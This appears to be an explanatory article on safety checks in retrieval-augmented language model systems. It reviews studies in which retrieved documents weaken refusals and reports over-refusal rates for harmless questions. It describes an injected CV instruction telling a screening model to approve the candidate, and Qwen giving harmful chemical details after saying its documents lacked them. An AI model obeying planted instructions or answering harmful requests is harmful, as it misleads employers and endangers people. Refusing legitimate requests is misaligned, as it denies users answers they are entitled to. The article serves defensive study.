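# Guardrails and safety-aligned decoding in retrieval-augmented language model systems

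## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where it can be checked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. The system finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Without documents, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that this is a poor basis for factual answers because models generate false information, lack information from after their training date, and have no access to a firm's internal files or a patient's records. According to IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?*, the name comes from a 2020 paper by Meta, then called Facebook.

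The documents a model retrieves may contain false or private text, and some may come from people who want to manipulate the answer. Operators have two main kinds of defence. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, alter or pass on a query, a document or an answer. Safety-aligned decoding changes how the system picks each next word so that unsafe text becomes less likely.

### From question to answer

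In an example from IBM Research, an employee named Alice learns that her son's school will finish early on Wednesdays for the rest of the year. She asks the company's assistant whether she can take vacation in half-days and whether she has enough left. Her question is the query, and answering it requires both her personnel file and the company's leave policy.

Much of the work happens before she types anything. The operator cuts the documents into passages of, say, 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An encoder model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. When the query arrives, the retriever computes an embedding for it too and returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

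$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $D_1$ to $D_N$ are the documents in the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $E$ is the encoder, $\sigma$ is a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and $k$ is the number of documents to return. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used $k = 5$. Older retrievers instead count the words that the query and document share, giving rare words more weight, so they can miss a policy headed "annual leave" when the employee types "vacation".

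The score $\sigma$ measures only how well a passage matches the query. It does not indicate whether the passage is true, who wrote it, or whether Alice has permission to read it.

Some systems add a reranker. The retriever encodes the query and each passage separately. This is fast because the passage embeddings already exist, but it loses detail. A reranker feeds the query and one passage into a model together and scores the pair. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker runs only on the retriever's best candidates and reorders them by score.

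A template then joins an instruction (answer from these documents), the retrieved documents and the question into a prompt. An and colleagues write the model's response as $r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$, where $G$ is the language model, $i$ the instruction, $D_k$ the retrieved documents, $q$ the question and $\oplus$ the joining. The model therefore receives the operator's instruction, Alice's question and passages by authors unknown to either of them as one continuous text. The model writes its answer, and the assistant shows it to Alice with links to the sources.

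Some systems vary how many times they run this sequence. In what Jurafsky and Martin call agent-based RAG, the system decides when to search and which collection to use, and for complex questions it may search again using what it found the first time. Each search brings in new text that needs checking.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

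Decoding is the choice of a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest, here "all", and tends to produce dull and repetitive text. Most systems sample instead: they draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, so that "the" comes up about a third of the time. A setting named temperature, written $\tau$, adjusts the draw by dividing every logit before the softmax:

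$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(u/\tau)$$

where $u$ is the list of logits and $y$ the list of probabilities. With $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and with $\tau = 0.1$ to 0.95. With $\tau = 10$ the four words become almost equally likely. Nothing inside the network has changed in any of these cases. Many safety-aligned decoding methods intervene at the same spot, between the model's scores and the final choice.

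Once the system has picked a token, that token joins the text from which the model predicts the next one. The probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the product

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{instruction};\ q;\ x_{<i})$$

in which $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. The retrieved documents $R(q)$ appear in every factor, so a bad passage can influence every word of the answer. Early tokens also shape later ones. And because sampling is random, the same query with the same documents can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, which anyone testing such a system has to allow for.

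### Four places to put a safeguard

A safeguard can act on the query, on the retrieved documents, during decoding, or on the answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a software library named NeMo Guardrails, covers three of these with its input, retrieval and output "rails", and describes the input and output kinds as the most common. (The library has further rails for steering a conversation and for controlling calls to other software.)

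A check on the query runs before the system searches or writes anything. It can reject the query or alter it, for example by masking private data, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes. Because it examines only the user's words, it can't detect that someone has tampered with the leave policy when Alice asks her innocent question.

Checking the retrieved documents closes part of that gap. The system can drop one suspect passage and keep the rest, so Alice still gets an answer. It can also use information that the model never receives, such as a file's origin or its access permissions. But it has to judge the passages before the model responds to them, and An and colleagues found that even safe documents can precede an unsafe answer. The check can also miss harmful passages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many defences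 at this stage search for anomalous text, while attackers now plant passages that are fluent and fit the rest of the collection.

Some guardrails test for relevance rather than harm. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that rejects a query when the average cosine similarity between the query and the retrieved passages falls below 0.3, and that later compares the answer with the passages in a similar way. This keeps the assistant on the subject of railways, but a similarity test alone would let through a question about how to sabotage a signal, because the question would closely match the signalling manuals.

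A safeguard that runs during decoding can use the query, the retrieved documents, the answer so far and the probability of every candidate for the next token. Checks outside the model normally have no access to those probabilities. A decoding method can also steer the model away from an unsafe sentence before the user sees any of it. However, it has to act before the sentence is complete, and it needs access to the model's internals, which a company using the model through an API may not have.

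The answer check comes last, so it can judge the meaning of the complete text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines an input guardrail as a classifier that labels the query, and an output guardrail as one that labels the answer in light of the query. Such an output guardrail does not receive the retrieved documents. It can recognise dangerous instructions or abuse, but if the answer tells Alice that she has six days left, it cannot check the number against her file. The operator can give it the documents too, but the extra text may make its safety judgements less reliable. Checking the finished answer also makes the user wait, unless the system shows words before checking them.

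### Who causes the harm, and who suffers it

The most familiar problem is a user who asks for something harmful. The victim is usually someone else, although a request about self-harm endangers the user, and An and colleagues add that unsafe answers can expose the provider to legal risk. This can happen with any language model, with or without retrieved documents, so Xu and colleagues exclude prompt-only attacks from their survey. Checking the query is the natural first defence because the evidence is in the user's own words.

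In indirect prompt injection, someone who never uses the system puts text in a document to give the model instructions that the user did not give. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing improper, but the employer gets a distorted shortlist and honest candidates lose out. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers can now prevent with queries that keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from instructions and data alike. David C concludes that a complete fix may never exist.

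A document can also do damage without containing any instruction. Suppose a page in the company's collection wrongly states that staff may no longer take half-days, and the assistant repeats this to Alice and cites the page. This is corpus poisoning if an outsider planted the page, but Alice is equally misled if the personnel department forgot to delete an old policy. A detector of hidden instructions won't catch the error, and the answer will pass a groundedness test, which checks whether the retrieved documents support it. The remedy has to start with the collection itself, which has received little attention in defence research. Among the studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 of 64 attack papers work mainly by tampering with the collection before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence papers act mainly at that stage.

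A leak of private text harms the people it describes and the organisation that holds it. It may happen because a user deliberately probes the system, or because an operator let the retriever search files that the user has no right to open. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. Retrieval may reduce leaks of private training data, a benefit IBM Research cites, because a model working from documents has fewer chances to repeat that data. However, it also allows private text to leak from the document collection. The leaked sentence may be polite and accurate, such as one stating how many vacation days a colleague has left, so a classifier trained to detect dangerous content is unlikely to flag it.

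Over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, is the harm that safeguards themselves cause. It hurts the user who needed the answer, such as a nurse asking about a dose. Usually the operator set a check too strictly or the developer trained the model to be too cautious, but outsiders can also cause over-refusal by planting text that provokes it. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested harmless questions alongside sets of retrieved passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Most of the passage sets contained harmful text by design, so the figures do not estimate refusal rates in ordinary use, but they show how much two models can differ in their reaction to the same harmful documents.

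### Guardrails outside the model, safety training inside it

Most chat models already refuse some requests without any guardrail. According to Jurafsky and Martin, after a model has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions, developers train it on pairs of possible replies, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, until it favours the accepted kind. This training changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the trained model includes the change.

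A guardrail doesn't change the model's parameters. She and colleagues note that an operator can update it independently and add it to an existing system without retraining anything. It can also enforce a rule that no model developer would have trained for, such as a ban on discussing other employees' pay. Decoding methods fall between training and guardrails, since they leave the parameters unchanged but act while the model is generating text.

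Neither approach is safe to rely on alone. Developers usually carry out safety training without retrieved documents, and An and colleagues showed that refusals can weaken once documents are present. Many guardrails are language models too, and have the same weaknesses as the models they guard. Xu and colleagues add that safety training and injection detectors act only after the text has reached the model, so they cannot by themselves prevent corpus poisoning or the extraction of private documents. To address those threats, they recommend controls on the collection, such as recording where each document came from and restricting who may retrieve it. If the retriever skips files that the user may not open, a classifier does not have to catch their contents later.

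### Measuring a check's mistakes

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. It typically produces a score, and the system acts on a text when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that an operator tests a query check on 1,000 queries, of which 100 are truly harmful, and obtains these invented counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
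|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful queries that the check flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. So even with a false-positive rate of 5%, more than a third of the flagged queries were harmless. Precision falls when harmful queries are rarer than in the test.

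Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5% here, but a check that passed everything would score 90% on the same queries. Google's machine-learning course gives a more extreme example in which 1% of items are bad, so a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate even though it catches none of the bad items.

All of these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it makes the check flag more queries, which raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, according to course notes from the Swiss university EPFL. Raising it might leave 60 harmful queries and only 9 harmless ones flagged. Precision would then rise to 87%, but 40 harmful queries would get through instead of 20. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines two conflicting ideals for a guard, which is "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every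 permitted one. Either is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by blocking nothing.

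## How retrieval changes what a model is willing to answer

Before adding a guardrail, an operator needs to measure how the system behaves without one, with the retriever switched on. Most safety tests give a model only a question. When several research groups repeated such tests with documents in the prompt, most of the models they tested answered harmful questions more often.

### The first large comparison

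An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets to eleven models. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to tailored financial advice. The retriever searched English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million paragraphs, by matching words rather than meanings. Each model answered every question first without retrieval, then with retrieved paragraphs and an instruction to use nothing else, and then with the same paragraphs and permission to add its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled the answers.

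Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they had documents. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. It failed in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge made almost no difference.

The natural suspect is the collection, since even Wikipedia describes how famous malware worked. To test this, the researchers had two models label the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models objected to the same paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions that came with an unsafe set and to 7.9% of those that came with a safe one, which together make up the overall rate:

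$$0.053 \times 31.5\% + 0.947 \times 7.9\% \approx 1.7\% + 7.5\% = 9.2\%$$

About four in five of the model's unsafe answers followed documents that neither labelling model had flagged as unsafe. A filter that removed every unsafe document set would have left the model's rate of unsafe answers at about 7.9%, more than 20 times its rate without documents.

Commercial models showed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the questions without documents, 11.4% with safe documents and 38.3% with unsafe ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust of the eleven models, with corresponding rates of 0.3%, 0.7% and 6.8%. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how their successors behave.

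Two models did not get worse with safe documents. Zephyr, whose safety training had been removed, already answered 38.5% of the questions unsafely without them. Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell slightly, from 3.4% to 2.2%, but only because it was bad at answering from documents. When the researchers gave it 445 harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers, it refused 22.2% of them, often stating that the information was not there. A low count of harmful answers can mean that a model fails to find answers in its documents, so a baseline needs to include harmless questions too.

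### Four possible explanations

An and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which the model gave an unsafe answer after receiving safe documents. In some cases, the model used the documents for a new purpose. For example, it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on escaping pursuit, and a passage on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added facts from its training, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents.

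There are four main explanations for the rise in harmful answers:

- The documents supply the answer, and the model passes it on.
- The topic of the documents prompts the model to recall harmful information that it would otherwise withhold.
- Summarising sources is a task that developers left out of safety training, so the model treats a harmful request as routine work.
- Any long prompt weakens refusals, whatever it contains.

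Which explanation is correct matters for defence, because screening documents for harmful content helps mainly if the documents supply the answer. An and colleagues found that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents made harmful answers more likely. These findings do not settle the question, because adding documents increases both the length of the input and the amount of on-topic material.

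### A benchmark with four conditions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of using a retriever. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that the articles could answer, on subjects from fraud to explosives. Five open models were then given 346 of these questions in four conditions: with no documents, with one document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer, and with random harmless documents on subjects such as birds or gardens. The last two conditions usually had three documents each. Whenever there were documents, the prompt told the model to use only those.

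An automated audit found that the answer-bearing document fully answered the question in 58% of cases and partly answered it in the rest. None of the on-topic sets answered it.

The study scored accuracy separately from harmfulness. A response to a harmful question was accurate if it gave the specific information requested. The study also included 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, an existing benchmark, to check that the models could use documents at all. The figures are percentages of accurate responses.

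| Model | Harmless questions, answer supplied | Harmful questions, no documents | Harmful, answer supplied | Harmful, on-topic documents | Harmful, random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

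Every model gave the harmful information far more often when a document contained it. Llama and Phi, the most cautious of the five, still did so for about 41% of the questions. On-topic documents without the answer lowered accuracy for three models and raised it slightly for Phi and Qwen. Accuracy understates willingness to answer here, because a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal.

All five models read well enough to answer more than 80% of the harmless questions correctly, so Gemma-7B's weakness does not explain these results. Models that read better tended to be less dangerous (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what the researchers had expected, though five models provide only weak evidence.

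Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness with three safety classifiers and counted a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. All five models were most harmful when they had the answer and safest with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were unsafe roughly as often as they were without documents, or less often, while Phi stayed slightly above its very low rate without documents. Qwen was the third safest model without documents, but the least safe with either the answer or on-topic material. In one case it refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent, but when given on-topic documents, it said they lacked the information and then described the process anyway. An and colleagues had found that models mostly keep their safety ranking when documents are added, but tests without documents would have misled anyone who chose Qwen based on them.

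The low rates with random documents also need careful interpretation, because many of those refusals had nothing to do with safety. The model just reported that the documents did not cover the subject. When asked about a way of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without retrieved documents declined and suggested where to seek help. With gardening articles in the prompt, it said only that the articles did not mention the subject. Such a refusal may disappear once the retriever finds a better document, so it is worth counting separately from a refusal made for safety reasons.

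### How far the judges agree

The three classifiers were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged responses at random at its usual rate. The measure was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and just under 0.5 for each of them paired with ShieldGemma. With the accuracy verdict added as a fourth judge, a version of the measure for larger groups was 0.56, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement.

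Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of all responses and ShieldGemma flagged 16.9%, so they would agree on about 74% by chance alone. A kappa just under 0.5 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 86%, which is high largely because both judges considered most responses harmless. These figures imply that both judges flagged about 9% of the responses, while only one of the two flagged a further 14%.

Much of the disagreement between the guard models depends on the subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, against 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard, but it flagged 33.0% of those about chemical weapons, against 15.8% and 19.0%. The researchers ran ShieldGemma with four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, none of which mentions fraud. A bank that used ShieldGemma alone would conclude that its assistant was almost perfectly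 safe on fraud, its main concern.

The differences between the four conditions looked similar regardless of which judge was used. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than absolute rates, and rates from experiments with different judges should not be compared directly.

### Testing length, topic and task

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, ran an experiment that separates the explanations further. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. In most conditions the model received an address along with the request and fetched the page with a tool. The averages were:

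| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| On-topic page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| On-topic page fetched by the model | 2.66 |
| On-topic page fetched in an earlier turn, before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Fetched page that opposes the harm | 2.25 |
| Fetched page that enables the harm | 2.91 |
| Fetched page on another topic | 1.72 |

Length alone seems unlikely to be what makes refusals break down. Harmfulness was slightly lower with pages on another topic than with no page, and in the four-condition benchmark, random documents made every model safer. The most harmful condition in that benchmark supplied one document, while the others usually supplied three. This evidence is incomplete, because a prompt that tells the model to answer from irrelevant documents also gives it a reason to refuse that is unrelated to safety. Still, if length alone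 broke down refusals, some rise in harmfulness should have been visible.

The strongest support for the topic explanation comes from pages that oppose the harm, such as a fact-check or an emergency plan for bomb threats. These pages raised harmfulness in seven of the eight models, even though they argue against the request or contain nothing that would help with it. Off-topic pages about cash-machine malware, the drug MDMA and a flaw in Linux were not enough to do this, so a page has to match the request's topic closely rather than just cover a dangerous subject.

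Nawal and colleagues then looked for the source of the harmful details in cases where an opposing page had raised the harmfulness score of responses from two Qwen models. The pages scored about 2 on the harmfulness scale and the responses more than 4. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the responses did not appear on the page. Paraphrase alone would produce many new sequences, but in at least 79% of the cases they checked, the response was also closer in wording to what the same model writes with its refusals disabled than to the page. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the probability of beginning with a refusal was 0.83 with no page and 0.18 with an opposing page. When they replaced the page's topic words with neutral ones and kept its disapproving tone, the probability rose back to 0.65.

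This effect varies greatly between models, and the two 2026 experiments agree on which ones show it. Opposing pages had a statistically reliable effect on five of the eight models, three of them Qwen models. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable effect, and both were among the models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw return to their baseline with on-topic documents.

In the 2025 results, by contrast, most models became less safe even with safe documents, perhaps partly because the models were older. The definition of a safe document also differed. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as safe unless two models flagged it as unsafe, so they may have included some partial answers, whereas the later benchmark excluded any on-topic set that answered even part of the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also left out requests to compose harmful content and requests for specialist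 legal or medical advice. Harmless on-topic text might be expected to do most damage when the request is to compose something, such as a misleading speech about the climate, because this takes no secret facts, only a subject and a model that will write about it.

The remaining explanation concerns the task. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun acting on. In the experiment with web pages, the same text did more harm when the model fetched it than when the researchers pasted it in, and fetching the page in a separate turn before the harmful request removed that extra harm. But the differences are only about 0.2 points, and fetching an off-topic page did no harm. The task seems to add to the effect of the topic and cannot produce the rise by itself.

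### Models that decide when to search

In many newer systems, the model chooses whether to search and what to search for. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with the web. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with the web. On prompts that invite social stereotypes, some models with search refused less often than a copy of the same model whose parameters had been edited to remove refusals. Llama 3.2, for example, refused 80% of one such set normally, 74% after the editing and 50% with Wikipedia.

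Instructing models to consider ethics before searching and again before answering had mixed results. It raised Qwen's refusal rate from 55% to 77% with web search but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 76% with Wikipedia. Safety did not decline on harmless prompts.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss is largely independent of the retrieved text. One document was enough to cause most of it, and a more accurate search did not make it worse. But they varied only how much the system retrieved and how accurately. They never substituted irrelevant documents, the change that restored refusals in both 2026 experiments, so their results are compatible with the topic explanation.

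*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) compared a model alone, a system that always retrieves, and one that may search up to three times. On 313 harmful instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful output 14.3% of the time alone, 51.0% with automatic retrieval, and 27.3% when it could choose whether to search. The choice helps because the model can decline to search. After training that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions, the rate with optional search rose to 36.3%. Qwen-2.5-14B gave harmful output no more often with optional search than alone, although automatic retrieval doubled its rate.

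Harmful output went together with unsafe search queries, but this does not prove that the searches caused it, since a model already inclined to answer has more reason to search. The remedies tested are more informative. From a starting rate of 36.3% harmful output, removing unsafe documents brought the rate down only to 35.2%, and blocking unsafe queries brought it to 31.1%. Training the model on safety and factual accuracy together, with search available, brought it to 0.2% without reducing its accuracy on factual questions. This is good evidence that ordinary safety training had not covered answering with search, and that developers can extend it to do so. Part of the gain came from searching less, since on the same instructions the model searched 68.6% of the time before the joint training and 4.9% after it.

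Two other papers also suggest that the task affects whether a model refuses. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) links a hidden loss of safety to the training stage in which models learn to search. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports that giving a model a researcher role suppresses its recognition that it should refuse, based on measurements of the model's internal activity.

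### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models, partly because providers forbid such questions, which is why Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial systems. The evidence on stronger models suggests a smaller effect in the same direction. Nawal and colleagues gave opposing pages to six commercial or larger models, none of them current, and harmfulness rose in all six. The increase was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was more than for the average open model.

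Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and kinds of harm. This average does not show how retrieved documents affect the rate.

An operator can't use these results to predict the size of the effect in a particular system. The benchmark built on Wikipedia doesn't cover privacy, because Wikipedia contains no personnel files. What counts as harm also depends on the collection. An and colleagues note that answering legal questions may be appropriate for a system that searches statutes. An operator can get a useful baseline by running its own questions with and without documents from its own retriever, and keeping the retrieved text so that someone can check where each harmful answer came from. Existing lists of attacks are a poor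 substitute, because prompts tuned to defeat a model without documents mostly failed once An and colleagues added retrieval, even though retrieval made the same model more willing to answer plain harmful questions.

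## Turning a written policy into a classifier, and choosing what text it sees

In the baseline tests, ShieldGemma flagged almost none of the answers about fraud, because its four policies did not cover it. Adding a guardrail therefore starts with writing down what the system may and may not do. The operator then chooses a classifier that can apply this policy and decides whether the classifier receives only the user's query or the retrieved documents as well.

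### From a written rule to an action

Suppose Alice's employer decides that its assistant must not reveal one employee's pay to another. A classifier can't apply that sentence reliably, because it leaves open whether averages, pay bands or published figures count. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the non-profit ROOST helped to write, divides a policy into four parts. An instruction sets the task and the form of the answer, definitions fix the main terms, criteria separate violations from permitted text, and four to six short examples show cases close to the boundary. For the pay rule, the examples might look like this (the queries are invented):

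| Query | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pay range for my grade? | Allowed | Answer |
| What does Tom in accounts earn? | Not allowed | Block |
| Tom's payslip shows £3,100. Please ask personnel why mine is lower. | Allowed once the figure is gone | Rewrite, masking Tom's pay |
| What is the average salary in my team? | Unclear, since in a team of two it reveals the other person's pay | Send to a person |
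| List the salaries of the people I manage. | Allowed for a manager | Answer, with a warning that the figures are confidential |

The last query doesn't prove that the user manages anyone. The system has to get that fact from the personnel records or rely on access permissions, and rewording the policy won't help.

The guide's sample spam policy ties actions to severity. It labels both ordinary unwanted promotion and phishing "invalid", but also sends phishing to a reviewer. Each text gets two labels, one for whether it contains spam and one for whether the user is asking for spam. A request to write a sales message with ten links is a violation only under the second label. The same distinction is useful in a retrieval system, where a news report on a scam describes fraud without asking for help with it.

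OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to specify which rule prevails when two conflict. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. An operator can also run a draft policy over existing text before enforcing it, to find definitions that are too broad.

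### Classifiers with a fixed list of categories

Developers traditionally build a safety classifier by having people label thousands of texts under a policy and training a model on the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier never receives the policy. It learns the boundary from what the flagged examples have in common, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

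Llama Guard is a family of language models that Meta trained as classifiers for this task. Each call puts the conversation into a template that lists the hazard categories. Version 3 has 14 categories, from violent crimes (S1) to abuse of a code interpreter (S14), according to the *Llama Guard* page in mozilla.ai's documentation. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The system uses the probability of that first word as a score to compare with a threshold, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains.

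Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, judges images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It dates from 2025 and is the newest Llama Guard in *TRACE*'s (2026) table of guard models. The table marks every Llama Guard as unable to explain its verdicts or support user-defined categories. An operator can type a new category into the template, but the model has not been trained on where that category's boundary lies.

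Fixed categories work well for familiar dangers. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested classifiers on 1,100 harmful queries in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The best specialised model, Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9% of the harmful queries with a false-positive rate of 0.0% and took 0.19 seconds per query. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b, asked only whether each query was harmful, detected 93.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but took 0.72 seconds. Their detection rates did not differ significantly. Across all the systems tested on this kind of task, specialised classifiers were typically about five times faster, while cost depended more on how the operator ran the model than on whether it was specialised.

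The researchers left out borderline cases, so these queries were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The results are good evidence that a fixed-category model can catch a request for a weapon. They offer little guidance on the pay rule, where most of the difficulty is in borderline cases and no standard list of categories covers the subject.

### A model that reads the policy each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, takes the operator's policy and the text to judge as separate inputs. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict, so a reviewer can read that reasoning. The employer can change the pay rule by editing the prompt, and the new rule applies to the next query. OpenAI recommends this approach for risks that are changing quickly, subjects too nuanced for a small classifier, and operators who lack labelled examples,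 but acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

The reasoning makes the model slow and expensive to run. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning with its internal version of the model. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written reasoning with steps inside the network that produce no words. It reaches a verdict in 27 to 57 milliseconds, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out. GuardReasoner must therefore take several hundred milliseconds for each check, and a system that checks both the query and the answer would incur that delay twice.

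Consistency is harder to judge, because a model can follow each rule in a policy and still apply the policy wrongly. In an internal OpenAI test, a verdict counted as correct only if the model was right under every policy in the prompt. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the much bigger GPT-5 scored 43.2%.

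*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test, with three policies of increasing difficulty for each of 1,000 conversations. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions that can reverse the verdict on another rule, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. A typical conversation violates five to seven rules, and a model scores an exact match only if it names all of them and no others. The figures below are percentages of exact matches.

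| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules that interact | Interacting rules in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

Exact match is a strict standard, since a guardrail that blocks a query for any violation needs to find only one. Still, the rise from 2.0% to 42.3% shows that gpt-oss-safeguard can judge most rules individually but has trouble with how they combine. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since surpassed, depends much less on having the policy divided up.

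Checking one rule at a time takes 29 calls for a policy of 29 rules, and someone must first work out which exceptions apply to which rule, as the researchers did for this test. Policy writers may get part of the benefit with less work by putting each exception inside the rule it modifies, instead of collecting exceptions at the end.

Zhang and colleagues found that, with independent rules, a common error was matching a keyword without checking who made the statement or whether it was being denied. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook claims the chatbot had attributed to someone else for the chatbot's own. This mistake is especially likely with a retrieval system, because its answers often report what documents claim.

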